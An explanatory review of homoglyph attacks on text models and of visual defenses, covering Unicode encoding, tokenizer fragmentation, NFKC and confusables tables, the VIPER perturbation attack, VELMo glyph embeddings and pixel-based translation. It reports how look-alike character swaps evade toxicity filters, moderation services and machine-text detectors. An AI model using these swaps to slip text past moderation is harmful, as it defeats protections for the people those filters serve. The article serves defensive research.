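# Visual character embeddings and pixel-based text models as defenses against homoglyph attacks

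## How look-alike characters defeat text models

A homoglyph is a character that looks identical or nearly identical to another character but has a different character code. The standard example is the Latin letter a and the Cyrillic letter а, which look alike in nearly every font but have unrelated codes. In a homoglyph attack, someone replaces ordinary letters with such look-alikes. People can still read the text easily, but a program that works from the codes may no longer recognise the words. The target can be a spam filter, a toxicity classifier, a translation system or a detector of machine-written text.

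One family of defenses gives the model the shapes of the characters. Some systems compute a vector, called a visual character embedding, from a picture of each character. Others draw the whole text as an image and feed it to a pixel-based model. Both approaches are meant to reduce the mismatch between how computers store text and how people see it.

### Codes, bytes and shapes

The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, its code point, which programmers write in base 16 after the prefix "U+". UnicodeFYI's *LATIN SMALL LETTER A vs CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER A* lists the Latin a as U+0061 (97 in decimal) and the Cyrillic а as U+0430 (1072). They have separate code points because they belong to separate alphabets.

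To save or send text, software converts code points into bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255. The usual scheme, UTF-8, uses one byte for a basic English letter, two for a Cyrillic letter and three for a Chinese character, according to the University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series*. The Latin a becomes the single byte 61 in base 16. The Cyrillic а becomes two bytes, D0 B0, according to the reference page *U+0430 Cyrillic Small Letter A*.

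A character's shape comes from a font, not from these numbers. A font is a file that holds a drawing, or glyph, for each character it covers. To render encoded text, a program looks up the glyphs in a chosen font at a chosen size and produces an image. Many different codes can produce the same image. For example, a table on the mailing-list server of IANA, the body that coordinates internet names and numbers, marks the Latin a as identical to U+0430.

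### What a model receives

Most language models take in lists of numbers rather than letters. A program called a subword tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies one row of a large embedding table. That row is a list of values, called a vector, which enters the model. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its tokenizer turns "Hello world" into the numbers 15496 and 995, in an example from *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), a guide on the fast.ai website.

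Byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common method, builds the vocabulary by counting. It starts from the smallest symbols, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of training text, merges it into a new symbol, and repeats until the vocabulary is full. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes most tokenizers as compressors because common words end up as single tokens and rare strings stay in fragments. A word with one Cyrillic letter among Latin ones is very rare, so it stays in fragments.

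The word "bank" can be written with the usual Latin a, a Cyrillic а, or the full-width ａ used in East Asian typesetting.

| | Latin a | Cyrillic а | Full-width ａ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word | bank | bаnk | bａnk |
| Code points | U+0062 U+0061 U+006E U+006B | U+0062 U+0430 U+006E U+006B | U+0062 U+FF41 U+006E U+006B |
| UTF-8 bytes | 62 61 6E 6B | 62 D0 B0 6E 6B | 62 EF BD 81 6E 6B |
| Image | the normal word | the same, or very nearly | a visibly wider a |
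| After NFKC | bank | bаnk (no change) | bank |
| After NFKC and the confusables table | bank | bank | bank |

A byte-level BPE tokenizer can only build the token "bank" through merges that include the byte 0x61, which encodes the Latin "a". Replacing that letter with its Cyrillic look-alike removes the byte, so the tokenizer has to cover the word with other, smaller pieces. This holds for a byte-level BPE vocabulary of any size.

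Replacing one character with a look-alike can split a word from one token into several. In *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, Salesky, Etter and Post (2021) give the example of "really", which is one token under a BPE vocabulary of about 5,000 pieces. Replacing the second l with the digit 1 produces five tokens: re, a, l, 1, y. The developer paultendo, in *Your LLM reads Unicode codepoints, not glyphs. That's an attack surface*, reports that "assumes" is also a single token, but splits into byte-level pieces when its a is replaced with a Cyrillic letter. The post also cites a 2024 study, *SilverSpeak*, in which replacing 10% of the characters with homoglyphs changed 70% of the tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer.

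The fragments are a problem because a model learns each token's vector from the contexts in which that token appears during training. The vector for "bank" comes to reflect money and rivers, while the fragments' vectors reflect the other text in which they appeared. Nothing in the embedding table records that U+0061 and U+0430 look alike, so the model has to infer the word from context, if it can.

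### Repairing the codes

An obvious remedy is to turn look-alikes back into ordinary letters before the tokenizer runs. Unicode has a standard procedure, called normalization, for handling characters that have more than one valid encoding. The letter é, for example, can be a single code point or a plain e followed by a combining mark, which software draws onto the character before it. The simpler normalization forms convert both versions to the same encoding. A broader form, NFKC, also replaces what the standard calls compatibility variants, such as ligatures, superscripts, circled digits and full-width letters, with ordinary characters. It turns the full-width ａ into a plain a, as UnicodeFYI's *NFKC (Compatibility Composition)* shows.

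NFKC normalization does not change the Cyrillic а to the Latin a. It merges different forms of the same abstract character, and Unicode defines these two letters as different characters, even though they have the same shape.

NFKC helps a good deal where it applies. Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers, and only the tokenizer from the multilingual model XGLM applied NFKC. On English questions written in Unicode styling characters, the models lost on average 53% of the accuracy they had on the plain versions, while the XGLM variant lost 11%. However, this tokenizer can no longer represent the styled characters at all, even when they matter. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) warns against applying NFKC blindly to arbitrary text because it erases distinctions that can carry meaning. For example, it turns i⁹ into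 i9.

Unicode Technical Standard #39 has a separate confusables table for look-alikes from different alphabets. Each line maps a source character to a prototype, such as the Cyrillic с to the Latin c or the Cyrillic а to the Latin a. The table maps about 6,565 characters, by paultendo's count in *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026) uses the table to test whether two strings are confusable. For text that runs left to right, software splits accented letters into letter and mark, deletes characters that are normally invisible, replaces every remaining character with its prototype, and splits the accents again. The result is the string's skeleton. Two strings are confusable exactly when their skeletons match, as with "paypal" and "pаypаl", which has two Cyrillic letters.

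The Consortium designed the skeleton for comparing names, such as web addresses, and says that it is not for display. Running a whole document through the table would corrupt the text. In one of the standard's own worked examples, the digit 1 becomes a small l, a change that would garble prices, and ordinary Russian text would become a mix of Cyrillic and Latin letters. The table also classes characters as either confusable or not, with no degrees of likeness, so if X looks like Y and Y looks like Z, then X and Z count as confusable too. The Consortium concedes that this makes the test overly inclusive in some cases. The test can also be too narrow, as the same developer compared glyphs across 230 fonts and reports 793 look-alike pairs that the table lacks.

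### How much damage the swaps do

Creanga and Dinu (October 2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, tested a detector of machine-written text based on RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that many classifiers build on. They replaced a set share of the characters in machine-written English texts with homoglyphs and counted how many texts the detector still caught. It caught all of them with no swaps, 87% with 5% of characters swapped (about 15 per text), and 59% with 20% swapped (about 60 per text). Raising the share to 30% made no further difference.

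NFKC had no effect on this attack, and 41% of the texts escaped with or without it. Applying a lookup table of common confusables before tokenization cut that share to 2%.

Any visual defense has to compete with that last number, since a lookup takes almost no compute and leaves the model unchanged. The lookup probably did well here because the attack used well-known pairs, which a list of such pairs can reverse. An adversary who knows the list can use pairs outside it. More elaborate tools for restoring the original letters appeared in 2025 and 2026. The experiment also covers only one detector, in English, and it was not a very good one. At its default threshold, it labelled 76.3% of human-written scientific abstracts as machine-made. A detector so biased towards "machine" may be harder to push towards "human", which could partly explain why the attack levelled off.

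The largest chat models seem to cope much better. In paultendo's tests, which covered four models and more than 130 calls, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 interpreted every altered document correctly, even with 57% of the characters replaced. The altered text did cost more to process, with one 95-line contract going from 881 tokens to 4,567. These results come from a personal blog whose author maintains a tool for cleaning up confusables, though the finding that these models understand the text without help does little to promote that tool. The post contrasts them with a study by Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov in which FinBERT, a small model for financial text, failed to match 99.1% of altered headlines to the right company's shares. A large model can reconstruct a clause from the surrounding text, which is harder for a classifier or name-matcher that depends on particular tokens. Such components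 often filter text before it reaches a larger model.

Many experiments on visual defenses use translation instead of classification, and they report one of two scores, both on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human reference translation, with a penalty for output that is too short. chrF compares short sequences of characters, so the right word in a slightly wrong form still gets partial credit. The Russian-to-English subword model of Salesky and colleagues scored 25.4 BLEU on clean text, but only 1.6 after they substituted a Latin look-alike for every Cyrillic letter that had one in their mapping.

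Perturbation rates, which measure how much of a text is altered, are not directly comparable across experiments. Creanga and Dinu counted characters, while Salesky and colleagues altered each word with a given probability. Swapping 20% of the characters affects far more than 20% of the words, since an English word has about five letters. Results also depend on how the swaps are chosen. Random noise places them by chance, while an optimized attack tries many alterations against a particular model and keeps those that make it fail. A model can therefore handle random noise well and an optimized attack badly.

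### Three kinds of change

"Look-alike" covers changes that are quite different from the point of view of a model that works from images.

In the simplest case, the character codes change but the rendered text looks the same. The Cyrillic а in "bаnk" produces the same pixels as the Latin letter if the font uses the same glyph for both. Invisible characters, such as the zero-width space, also change the code sequence, usually without affecting how the text looks.

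An accent changes only a small part of the image, so "bánk" is still easy to read as "bank". Salesky and colleagues calculated that adding the optional vowel marks to Arabic text adds only about 1–5% to the pixels, yet each mark inserts a code point between two letters and breaks up the sequence that a subword tokenizer needs. Imperfect homoglyphs also change the image slightly. The Cyrillic к resembles a Latin k but lacks its tall stem, so "bаnк", written with a Cyrillic а and к, does not look exactly like "bank".

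Other substitutions rely on convention, as in "b4nk". Readers understand the 4 because they know the habit of writing numerals for letters, often called leetspeak. Shape plays only a small part. Salesky and colleagues point out that in many fonts a 4 looks no more like an a than a 7 looks like a z. A model that has only learned what letters look like has little reason to read the 4 as an a.

### The same-image argument

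The case for visual defenses is that a model that receives only images of text cannot distinguish texts that look identical. Let r(x) be the image that the renderer produces from a text x, and let f be a model whose only input is that image, so that its output is f(r(x)). If two texts x and y have the same image, then r(x) = r(y), and so f(r(x)) = f(r(y)). The model must treat "bank" and "bаnk" alike because their images are identical. *When Vision Fails* (Boucher, Blessing and colleagues, 2023) gives the same idea as a design goal, that all encodings that render to the same image should reach the model as the same input.

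The argument makes no assumption about how the model was trained or how clever the attacker is, and it needs no list of known pairs, which is an advantage over the confusables table. It does require the images to match pixel for pixel in the font that the defender's renderer uses, which may not be the font on the reader's screen. If the renderer's font has no Cyrillic letters, the renderer may borrow them from another font or draw an empty box, and the images will then differ. The character codes must also not reach the model by another route. A visual character embedding gives the same vector for identical glyph images, but if the system also adds an ordinary embedding of the code point, the model's inputs differ again. If the model picks its output partly at random, the guarantee covers the probabilities, not each answer.

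The argument implies only that a model will treat look-alike strings the same way, whether or not that treatment is correct. A model that misjudges "bank" will misjudge "bаnk" in the same way. A model that receives only pixels also cannot distinguish a forged "pаypаl" from the real name, so it is unsuitable for detecting this kind of tampering.

The guarantee no longer holds when the images are similar but not identical. A small change in the picture often causes only a small change in the output, but nothing in the mathematics of a neural network requires this. Image classifiers can fail on alterations that people barely notice, and in 2023 Boucher and colleagues used accent marks to cause similar failures in models that work from rendered text. How well a visual defense handles accents, imperfect homoglyphs and numerals in place of letters must be tested by experiment, and the results can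 depend on the model, the font and whether anyone was searching for its weak points.

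## The VIPER attack and visual character embeddings, 2019

Researchers first computed character vectors from glyph images to process Chinese and Japanese text. These scripts have thousands of characters, many of them rare. An ordinary embedding table has a separate learned vector for each character and leaves out useful information in the characters' shapes. For example, the characters for snow, hail and thunder all contain the character for rain.

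In *Learning Character-level Compositionality with Visual Features*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2017) drew each character as a 36×36 image and turned it into a vector with a convolutional neural network (CNN), which can detect the same shape in different parts of an image. They used these vectors to sort Chinese, Japanese and Korean Wikipedia titles into 12 categories. On the 100 traditional Chinese titles with the rarest characters, the visual model got 49% right, compared with 22% for a model using an ordinary table of character vectors. Across all titles, the visual model did slightly worse in Chinese and Japanese and clearly worse in Korean (42% against 48%), and it took 30 times as long to train.

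Such a model tends to give similar vectors to characters that look similar, even when their meanings differ. Dai and Cai (2017), in *Glyph-aware Embedding of Chinese Characters*, give the examples of 土 (soil) and 士 (roughly the English suffix -er), and 人 (person) and 入 (enter). This is a drawback in processing ordinary Chinese, where such pairs must be distinguished, but it is also the reason to try glyph vectors against homoglyph attacks, since a defense has to match characters that look alike.

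Dai and Cai also measured how well a model predicted the next Chinese character by its perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. An ordinary table scored 47.5 and a CNN that processed the glyphs scored 55.5. Raw pixels fed through a single layer without convolution did much worse, at 71.5.

Shimada's 2017 thesis on classifying Japanese documents, *視覚文字表現と深層学習による文書分類法*, already treated look-alikes such as the hyphen, the dash and the Japanese long-vowel mark as part of the problem. Shimada trained a network to compress each glyph into a short vector that a second network could use to redraw it. The half-width and full-width opening brackets ended up with the same vector. In a test of identifying who wrote 23 literary works, the glyph vectors got 12 right and an ordinary embedding table got 15. When Shimada blanked out about a fifth of the characters at random during training, the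 glyph vectors got 19 and the table got 18. The sample was very small, and in a larger test on newspaper articles the glyph vectors did better with or without the blanking. Still, a similar dependence on damaged training text appeared in 2019.

### How VIPER alters a text

Eger, Şahin and colleagues used glyph images for both attack and defense in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019). Their attack program, VIPER ("visual perturber"), replaces each character in a text independently with probability p, choosing the replacement from up to 20 near neighbors of the original. At p = 0.1 a five-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one replacement, and at p = 0.4 the chance is 92%.

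The neighbors come from one of three lists, which the paper calls character embedding spaces. All three lists are limited to the first 30,000 Unicode characters.

The image-based space (ICES) compares characters pixel by pixel, so neighbors look similar but may be different letters. For example, the Greek capital lambda, Λ, is a neighbor of A.

The description-based space (DCES) uses the official Unicode names. The characters a and à are neighbors because their names, LATIN SMALL LETTER A and LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH GRAVE, both refer to a small A. Most neighbors are variants of the same letter, but characters with similar names can look different. The Cyrillic и, for example, is a neighbor of i, although it looks like a mirrored N. DCES also misses some excellent look-alikes, such as the Cyrillic р, which looks just like a Latin p but is named CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ER.

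The easy space (ECES) gives each of the 52 upper- and lower-case English letters one hand-picked neighbor, which is the same letter with an accent above or below, such as ĉ for c.

Eger and colleagues attacked models with the description-based and easy spaces. They kept the image-based space for the defense because an attacker using the same space would in effect know how the defense worked. They mention that swapping in the Cyrillic а would be an even simpler attack, but they did not test exact homoglyphs separately. Their results therefore mostly cover accents and imperfect look-alikes, for which the same-image argument gives no guarantee.

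VIPER alters characters at random because it uses no information about the model under attack. OpenAttack, a software library for testing text classifiers, includes a stronger program with the same name. It makes up to 120 random versions of a text and stops at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. If each version had a 2% chance of fooling the classifier, 120 independent tries would succeed 91% of the time, so results from the two programs are not comparable.

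### Whether people can read the result

Eger and colleagues asked six university employees and students, all with native or near-native English, to type the original versions of altered sentences. They scored each answer by edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the answer into the original, divided by the length of the longer of the two. Even at p = 0.8, the annotators recovered at least 93% of the characters on average in every condition. They typed 75% of the accented sentences exactly right, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones, where they also made copying slips such as using the wrong kind of quotation mark.

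Image-based replacements caused more errors than description-based ones. They can turn an h into a b, and they also alter digits, which readers can rarely work out from context. In one of the paper's examples, "3,000 workers" became "3,080".

A 93% character recovery rate would leave only about 70% of five-letter words fully correct if errors fell at random, although in practice they probably cluster in a few difficult words. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, found that description-based replacements become very hard to read when they cover a large share of the characters. They collected their legibility judgments on single words, without the sentence context that helped the 2019 annotators guess. An attacker who wants readers to follow the text easily would probably choose a fairly low p, so the results at low p matter most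 in practice.

### From pixels to VELMo

Eger and colleagues compute a character's visual embedding without any learning. A program draws the character as a 24×24 grayscale image, in which each pixel is a number from 0 to 255. It then joins the 24 rows end to end into a vector of 576 numbers.

To compare two such vectors u and v, the program computes their cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

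Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If ink counts as 1 and blank paper as 0, the similarity runs from 0 for images that share no ink to 1 for identical images.

A 5×5 grid is enough to show how this works. The table compares a vertical stroke with three other images.

| | Stroke | One pixel missing | Single dot | Shifted one column |
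|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 00100 | 00100 | 00000 | 00010 |
| Row 2 | 00100 | 00100 | 00000 | 00010 |
| Row 3 | 00100 | 00100 | 00100 | 00010 |
| Row 4 | 00100 | 00100 | 00000 | 00010 |
| Row 5 | 00100 | 00000 | 00000 | 00010 |
| Similarity to the stroke | 1 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0 |

The stroke has five ink pixels, so its length as a vector is √5. With one pixel missing it has four, so its length is 2. The two images share four pixels, so their cosine similarity is 4 / (2√5) = 0.89. The shifted stroke shares no pixels with the original, so their similarity is 0. A single dot that overlaps the original stroke is therefore more similar to it than the same stroke moved one column to the right.

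Changes of size cause the same problem, since a small raised ˢ shares few pixels with a full-size s. Eger and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors for such pairs have low similarity, and suggest that a CNN insensitive to size might do better.

The vectors then go into ELMo, a 2018 language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. ELMo looks up a vector for every character in a word and combines them into a word vector with filters that slide along the word. Two further layers then adjust each word vector according to the words before and after it. Because ELMo builds word vectors from characters, it has no fixed vocabulary and can produce a vector for any altered spelling.

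Eger and colleagues trained two versions of ELMo. SELMo ("standard ELMo") learns its character vectors during training as usual, but has vectors for 30,000 characters instead of 256. VELMo ("visually informed ELMo") uses the 576-number glyph vectors and keeps them fixed while the layers above them learn.

SELMo has little chance to learn a useful vector for a character that is rare in the training text, such as ĉ. The nearest neighbors of ordinary letters in SELMo were largely random, and many were Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters. VELMo places ĉ near c even if ĉ never appeared in training, because the images of the two characters share most of their pixels. The extra computation should be small, since a program can draw each glyph once and store the result.

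### How far performance fell

The experiments covered four tasks. Letter-to-sound conversion turns a spelling such as "wretchedly" into a pronunciation, working directly on characters without ELMo. Part-of-speech tagging labels each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech. Chunking groups words into units such as noun phrases. Toxic-comment classification gives online comments any of six labels, including "threat" and "insult". To compare the tasks, the researchers divided each system's score under attack by its score on clean text.

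With description-based replacements at p = 0.4, all three taggers tested, two of them from other research groups, kept less than 60% of their clean accuracy. Chunking performance fell further. The largest drop reported for any task and attack is 82%. Letter-to-sound conversion lost 40% at p = 0.1, while toxic-comment classification did not lose 30% until p = 0.9.

"Text Processing Like Humans Do" suggests that character-level tasks suffer most and sentence-level tasks least, but warns that the tasks use different metrics. The letter-to-sound score is the inverse of the error, so a 40% loss means that errors rose by about two thirds. The toxicity score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, and guessing scores 0.5. A perfect classifier that lost 30% would fall from 1 to 0.7 and lose 60% of its advantage over guessing. The toxicity classifier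 was therefore less robust than its percentage loss suggests.

Accents did about as much damage as description-based replacements, although people found accents much easier to read. A model like SELMo treats ĉ as an unfamiliar character, even though it looks like c.

A few words accounted for much of the damage to the toxicity classifier. At p = 0.1, about 24% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score after the attack. In 55% of these cases, VIPER had altered at least one word from a list of 20 offensive words. In one example, accenting one letter in a slur and one elsewhere in the comment cut the combined toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11. An attacker could do similar damage by altering only the offensive words.

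### Four shields

Eger and colleagues tested four defenses, which they call shields:

- **Adversarial training** runs VIPER on the training text at p = 0.2, mainly with image-based replacements, so that the system learns from altered examples. Higher rates did not seem to help.
- **Visual embeddings** replace learned character vectors with glyph vectors. The letter-to-sound system received them directly and the other systems received them through VELMo.
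- **The combined shield** uses adversarial training and visual embeddings together.
- **Rule-based recovery** swaps each non-standard character for the standard one with the most similar image before the text enters an ordinary model.

The table shows the effect of the shields that involve training or new embeddings, under description-based replacements at p = 0.5. Effects are in percentage points of the clean score.

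| | Tagging | Chunking | Letter-to-sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | +12 | +17 | no gain |
| Visual embeddings | slight loss | slight loss | large gain |
| Combined shield | about +20 | better than either alone | better than either alone |

The loss in tagging is surprising, since VELMo's input contains visual information that SELMo's almost entirely lacks. The authors suggest that ELMo's upper layers weaken the visual signal. To check, they compared each model's vectors for clean sentences with its vectors for altered copies. VELMo usually gave the closer match, in 70% to 95% of cases with image-based replacements, but the average difference between the two models was small. The authors think SELMo could infer many of the altered characters from context.

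Another of their checks makes dampening less convincing as a full explanation. They tested whether a sentence's vector was closer to the vector of its altered copy than to that of a random sentence. With description-based replacements at p = 0.4, this was true of 81% of sentences in VELMo and 38% in SELMo. With every character replaced, the figures were 34% and 1%. VELMo evidently preserves a good deal of visual information, at least in the average over a sentence. However, a tagger needs the vectors of individual words, which the check did not examine.

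The authors also mention domain shift, where a system trained on one kind of input receives another, and this seems to explain more. Without adversarial training, the tagger had learned only from the vectors of clean words, so VELMo could place an altered word fairly near the original and still produce a vector unlike those the tagger was trained on. The results for the combined shield fit this explanation. Once the tagger also trained on altered text, visual embeddings went from a slight loss to a gain of about eight points over adversarial training alone. Letter-to-sound conversion cannot settle the question, because it is a different task and also bypasses ELMo.

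The paper compares adversarial training to dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. If adversarial training helped only in the way dropout does, random replacement characters would work as well as look-alikes. Random replacements helped with tagging and toxic comments, but less than look-alikes did, so part of the benefit comes from the visual resemblance.

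Rule-based recovery almost completely undid the accent attack at every p. An accented letter keeps nearly all the pixels of the plain letter, so the most similar standard character is usually the right one. Recovery slightly lowered performance on clean text, which the authors attributed to foreign characters that belonged there. Their set of standard characters also excludes digits, so altered numbers may have contributed.

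Recovery also beat visual embeddings alone throughout, even though both rely on the same pixel comparisons. The VIPER paper compares recovery to translating a foreign text into English before applying an English classifier, so that the classifier gets the kind of input it was built for. However, a wrong guess permanently discards the original character. Against the more varied description-based replacements, the combined shield did better on every task except toxic comments. Systems from 2025 and 2026 also recover the original letters, but use trained models to do so.

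No shield fully restored performance under heavy attack. At p = 0.9, chunking with the combined shield reached less than 60% of its clean score.

### Larger images and learned vectors

Liu, Jiang and Wu (2020), in *Visual Attack and Defense on Text*, tried to fix the problem with letters that differ in position or size. They trained a CNN to identify 4,378 characters from centered 100×100 images. Each character appeared in 320 versions, made from eight fonts, two sizes and 20 rotation angles. They also added speckled noise. They used the 1,152 numbers from the last convolutional layer as the character's vector. Centering removes differences in position, and training on two sizes pushes the network to give less weight to size.

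The learned vectors produced more convincing look-alikes than raw pixels did. Three volunteers judged up to 20 neighbors per letter from each method, or at most 1,040 across the 52 English letters. They accepted 697 from the learned vectors and 572 from raw pixels.

For the defense, Liu, Jiang and Wu placed a new, small CNN in front of a character-level text classifier and trained the two together on news stories, encyclopedia entries and Yelp reviews. They also separated training replacements from test replacements more strictly than Eger and colleagues had. By Eger and colleagues' own count, a character's 20 image-based and 20 description-based neighbors have four or five in common, so some replacements could appear in both training and testing, although they describe their description-based test replacements as unseen in training. Liu, Jiang and Wu took the neighbors shared by their own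 image-based list and the description-based one, and used half for training and the other half for testing.

The CNN made the classifier more robust without lowering its clean accuracy, and adversarial training helped further. However, the flat pixel vectors from 2019 did about as well when Liu, Jiang and Wu gave them the same adversarial training. Accuracy on Yelp reviews still fell by up to 15%, partly because some description-based neighbors look nothing like the original letter.

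Better vectors for finding look-alikes did not lead to a better defense, partly because the defense did not use those vectors. Its CNN learned only from the classification task, without the many fonts and rotations. In the news classifier, the CNN's vector for z had a similarity of only 0.77 and 0.69 to two other versions of the letter. The authors suspect that 20 neighbors per letter were too few, so the model memorized particular characters instead of learning what look-alikes have in common. A classifier trained on altered text may also learn which pixels matter, which would make the weakness in the 5×5 example less harmful.

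Later evidence also suggests that a more elaborate image model does not always measure resemblance better. Seth and colleagues used several methods to choose replacement characters and ranked 400 pairs of the resulting words by legibility. They preferred the raw-pixel choices 73% of the time, compared with 66% for the image model CLIP, 41% for BEiT and 23% for DETR. They then trained models to predict whether people could read an altered word. An OCR model scored 0.91 on F1, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1. ByT5, a language model that processes bytes, not images, scored 0.89. Seth and colleagues think it may have learned some visual resemblances from web text in which people write, for example, 0 for O.

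All these systems draw each character separately. The whole-sentence rendering that Salesky and colleagues introduced for translation in 2021 drops that restriction.

### VIPER against offensive-language filters

Rusert, Shafiq and Srinivasan (2022), in *On the Robustness of Offensive Language Classifiers*, ran VIPER on five systems that detect offensive tweets. On unaltered text, these systems caught between 54% and 69% of the offensive tweets, averaging 64%. Rusert and colleagues then tested a simple cleaning step, which looks up the Unicode name of each non-standard character and substitutes the letter that follows the word LETTER. For example, it replaces ȃ (LATIN SMALL LETTER A WITH INVERTED BREVE) with a.

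| VIPER setting | Average drop in points | Average drop after cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| Description-based, p = 0.1 | 20 | 6 |
| Description-based, p = 0.4 | 54 | 13 |
| Accents, p = 0.1 | 21 | 4 |
| Accents, p = 0.4 | 53 | 4 |

At p = 0.4 the attack left the systems almost useless, but a cleaning step that used no images or training repaired most of the damage. It probably repaired all the damage from accents, because each cleaned system had exactly the same result at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.4, which is hard to explain if any accents were still causing errors. The remaining differences, from a loss of 18 points in one system to a gain of 7 in another, more likely come from the cleaning's effect on the rest of the tweets.

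Name-based cleaning works particularly well against VIPER because the description-based space uses the same names to choose its replacements. It would do worse against real homoglyphs such as the Cyrillic р. That letter has ER in its name, so the rule would not turn it into the p that people see, but comparing glyph images would match the two letters. Visual methods have their clearest advantage over name-based cleaning in such cases, which VIPER's description-based and accent attacks leave out.

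Some models already have partial protection against accents. Seth and colleagues found that VIPER's accents barely affected Detoxify, a toxicity classifier based on the language model BERT, because BERT's tokenizer turned "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" back into "Thank you". But the two BERT-based systems that Rusert and colleagues tested lost 20 and 29 points to accents at p = 0.1. Both systems process tweets before the tokenizer runs, for example by splitting up hashtags, and this may have damaged the accented letters before the tokenizer could convert them back.

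Deployed filters remained vulnerable for years. *Toxicity Detection towards Adaptability to Changing Perturbations* (2024) tested several toxicity detectors, including commercial services from Google and OpenAI, and found that altered text lowered their accuracy by 10 to 45 points. On text with homoglyphs, OpenAI's moderation service was right 50.8% of the time, close to chance.

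## Translating from images of sentences, 2021

Salesky and colleagues rendered each source sentence as one long image and trained a translation model on slices of it. *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) credits them with bringing rendered text to machine translation. They wanted a model that could handle noisy text in general, including typos, so homoglyphs were only one of their tests.

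In *Looking beyond Unicode for Open-Vocabulary Text Representations*, a set of slides on the system, Salesky explains why the system draws whole sentences. Arabic letters change shape according to their neighbors, and a program that draws an Arabic vowel mark by itself misplaces it. Many languages are also written without spaces between words, so a system that drew one word at a time would first have to decide where each word ends.

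### From sentence to windows

The program draws the raw sentence as a grayscale image in a font from Google's Noto family, without tokenizing or normalizing it first. It then cuts the image into overlapping windows, which serve as tokens. Each window has the full height of the image and a fixed width w, and starts s pixels after the previous one, where s is the stride. An image W pixels wide gives about W/s windows, so a shorter stride means more overlap and a longer input.

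Salesky's slides use the sentence "Das ist ein Satz." ("This is a sentence."). The best German model had a window of 20 pixels and a stride of 5, and the average lengths in the paper work out at about six pixels per German character. If every character were exactly six pixels wide, the image would be 102 pixels wide, and it would begin with these windows:

| Window | Pixels | Contents |
|---|---|---|
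| 1 | 1–20 | D, a, s, start of the space |
| 2 | 6–25 | edge of D, a, s, space, edge of i |
| 3 | 11–30 | end of a, s, space, i |
| 4 | 16–35 | half of s, space, i, most of the next s |

The sentence would make about 21 windows at this stride and 11 at a stride of 10.

Each window passes through a convolutional block. The block slides a 3×3 grid of learned weights over the window and replaces each pixel with a weighted sum of that pixel and its eight neighbors. It then rescales the results, a step called batch normalization, and sets negative values to zero, a step called ReLU. A learned matrix turns the outcome into a vector e of the length that the translation model needs:

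e = P · flatten(ReLU(BN(K ∗ X)))

X is the window, K is the 3×3 grid, ∗ is convolution, BN is the rescaling and P is the matrix. "Flatten" joins the rows end to end, as Eger and colleagues did with their glyph images.

The vectors then enter an ordinary translation model built as a Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. Its encoder adjusts each vector based on all the others, and its decoder generates the English translation one subword at a time from a vocabulary of 10,000. The embedder and the Transformer learn together from pairs of sentences and translations. Unlike an OCR program, the system never has to label the letters in a window.

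The model receives only the rendered image, without character codes, so the same-image argument applies. The model is probably also less sensitive to small shifts than the 2019 pixel vectors were. At a stride of 5, a letter can start in five different positions relative to the windows, and a large training text will contain the common letters in all five.

### Accuracy and cost on clean text

The main experiments tested translation into English from seven languages, using transcripts of TED talks with roughly 200,000 training sentences per language. The comparison model was the same Transformer with BPE tokens for the source sentence, and the researchers tuned its vocabulary for each language.

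| Source language | BPE | Visual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 32.1 | 31.6 | −0.5 |
| German | 33.6 | 35.1 | +1.5 |
| French | 36.7 | 36.2 | −0.5 |
| Japanese | 14.4 | 13.1 | −1.3 |
| Korean | 17.0 | 16.6 | −0.4 |
| Russian | 25.4 | 25.0 | −0.4 |
| Chinese | 18.3 | 17.6 | −0.7 |

The visual model lost only 0.3 BLEU on average. Its lead in German is less certain than it looks, because 35.1 is the best score from 20 combinations of window and stride. Three of those German runs failed, with scores below 1. The other 17 ranged from 31.4 to 35.1 with no smooth pattern, and eight beat the BPE model's 33.6. Salesky and colleagues attributed the occasional failures to long inputs and small training batches, and found that larger batches usually prevented them.

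In *Visual text representations*, a short account of the project, Matt Post, one of the three researchers, called the TED datasets "tiny" and said larger ones were the obvious next question. The published paper includes two larger datasets, both built from the data for a 2020 news translation contest. The best visual model scored 32.9 against the text model's 33.9 with 4.9 million German sentence pairs, and 21.3 against 20.2 with 8.7 million Chinese pairs.

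Both of those visual models left out the convolution and fed the pixels through a single matrix. On the TED data the convolution had helped in every language, so it may mainly make up for a shortage of training text. Seven convolutional blocks, the depth of a competitive OCR system, did no better than one on average and took five times as long to train. The images OCR has to handle vary in background, size and lettering, unlike the clean, uniform type a renderer produces.

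The main drawback is the length of the input. The table gives the average number of tokens or windows per German sentence, the training time relative to BPE, and the best German score at each stride.

| Input | Length | Training time | Best German BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPE | 32.3 | 1.0× | 33.6 |
| Visual, stride 20 | 33.0 | 1.2× | 32.4 (smaller font) |
| Visual, stride 15 | 43.8 | 1.4× | 33.9 |
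| Visual, stride 10 | 65.5 | 2.0× | 34.8 |
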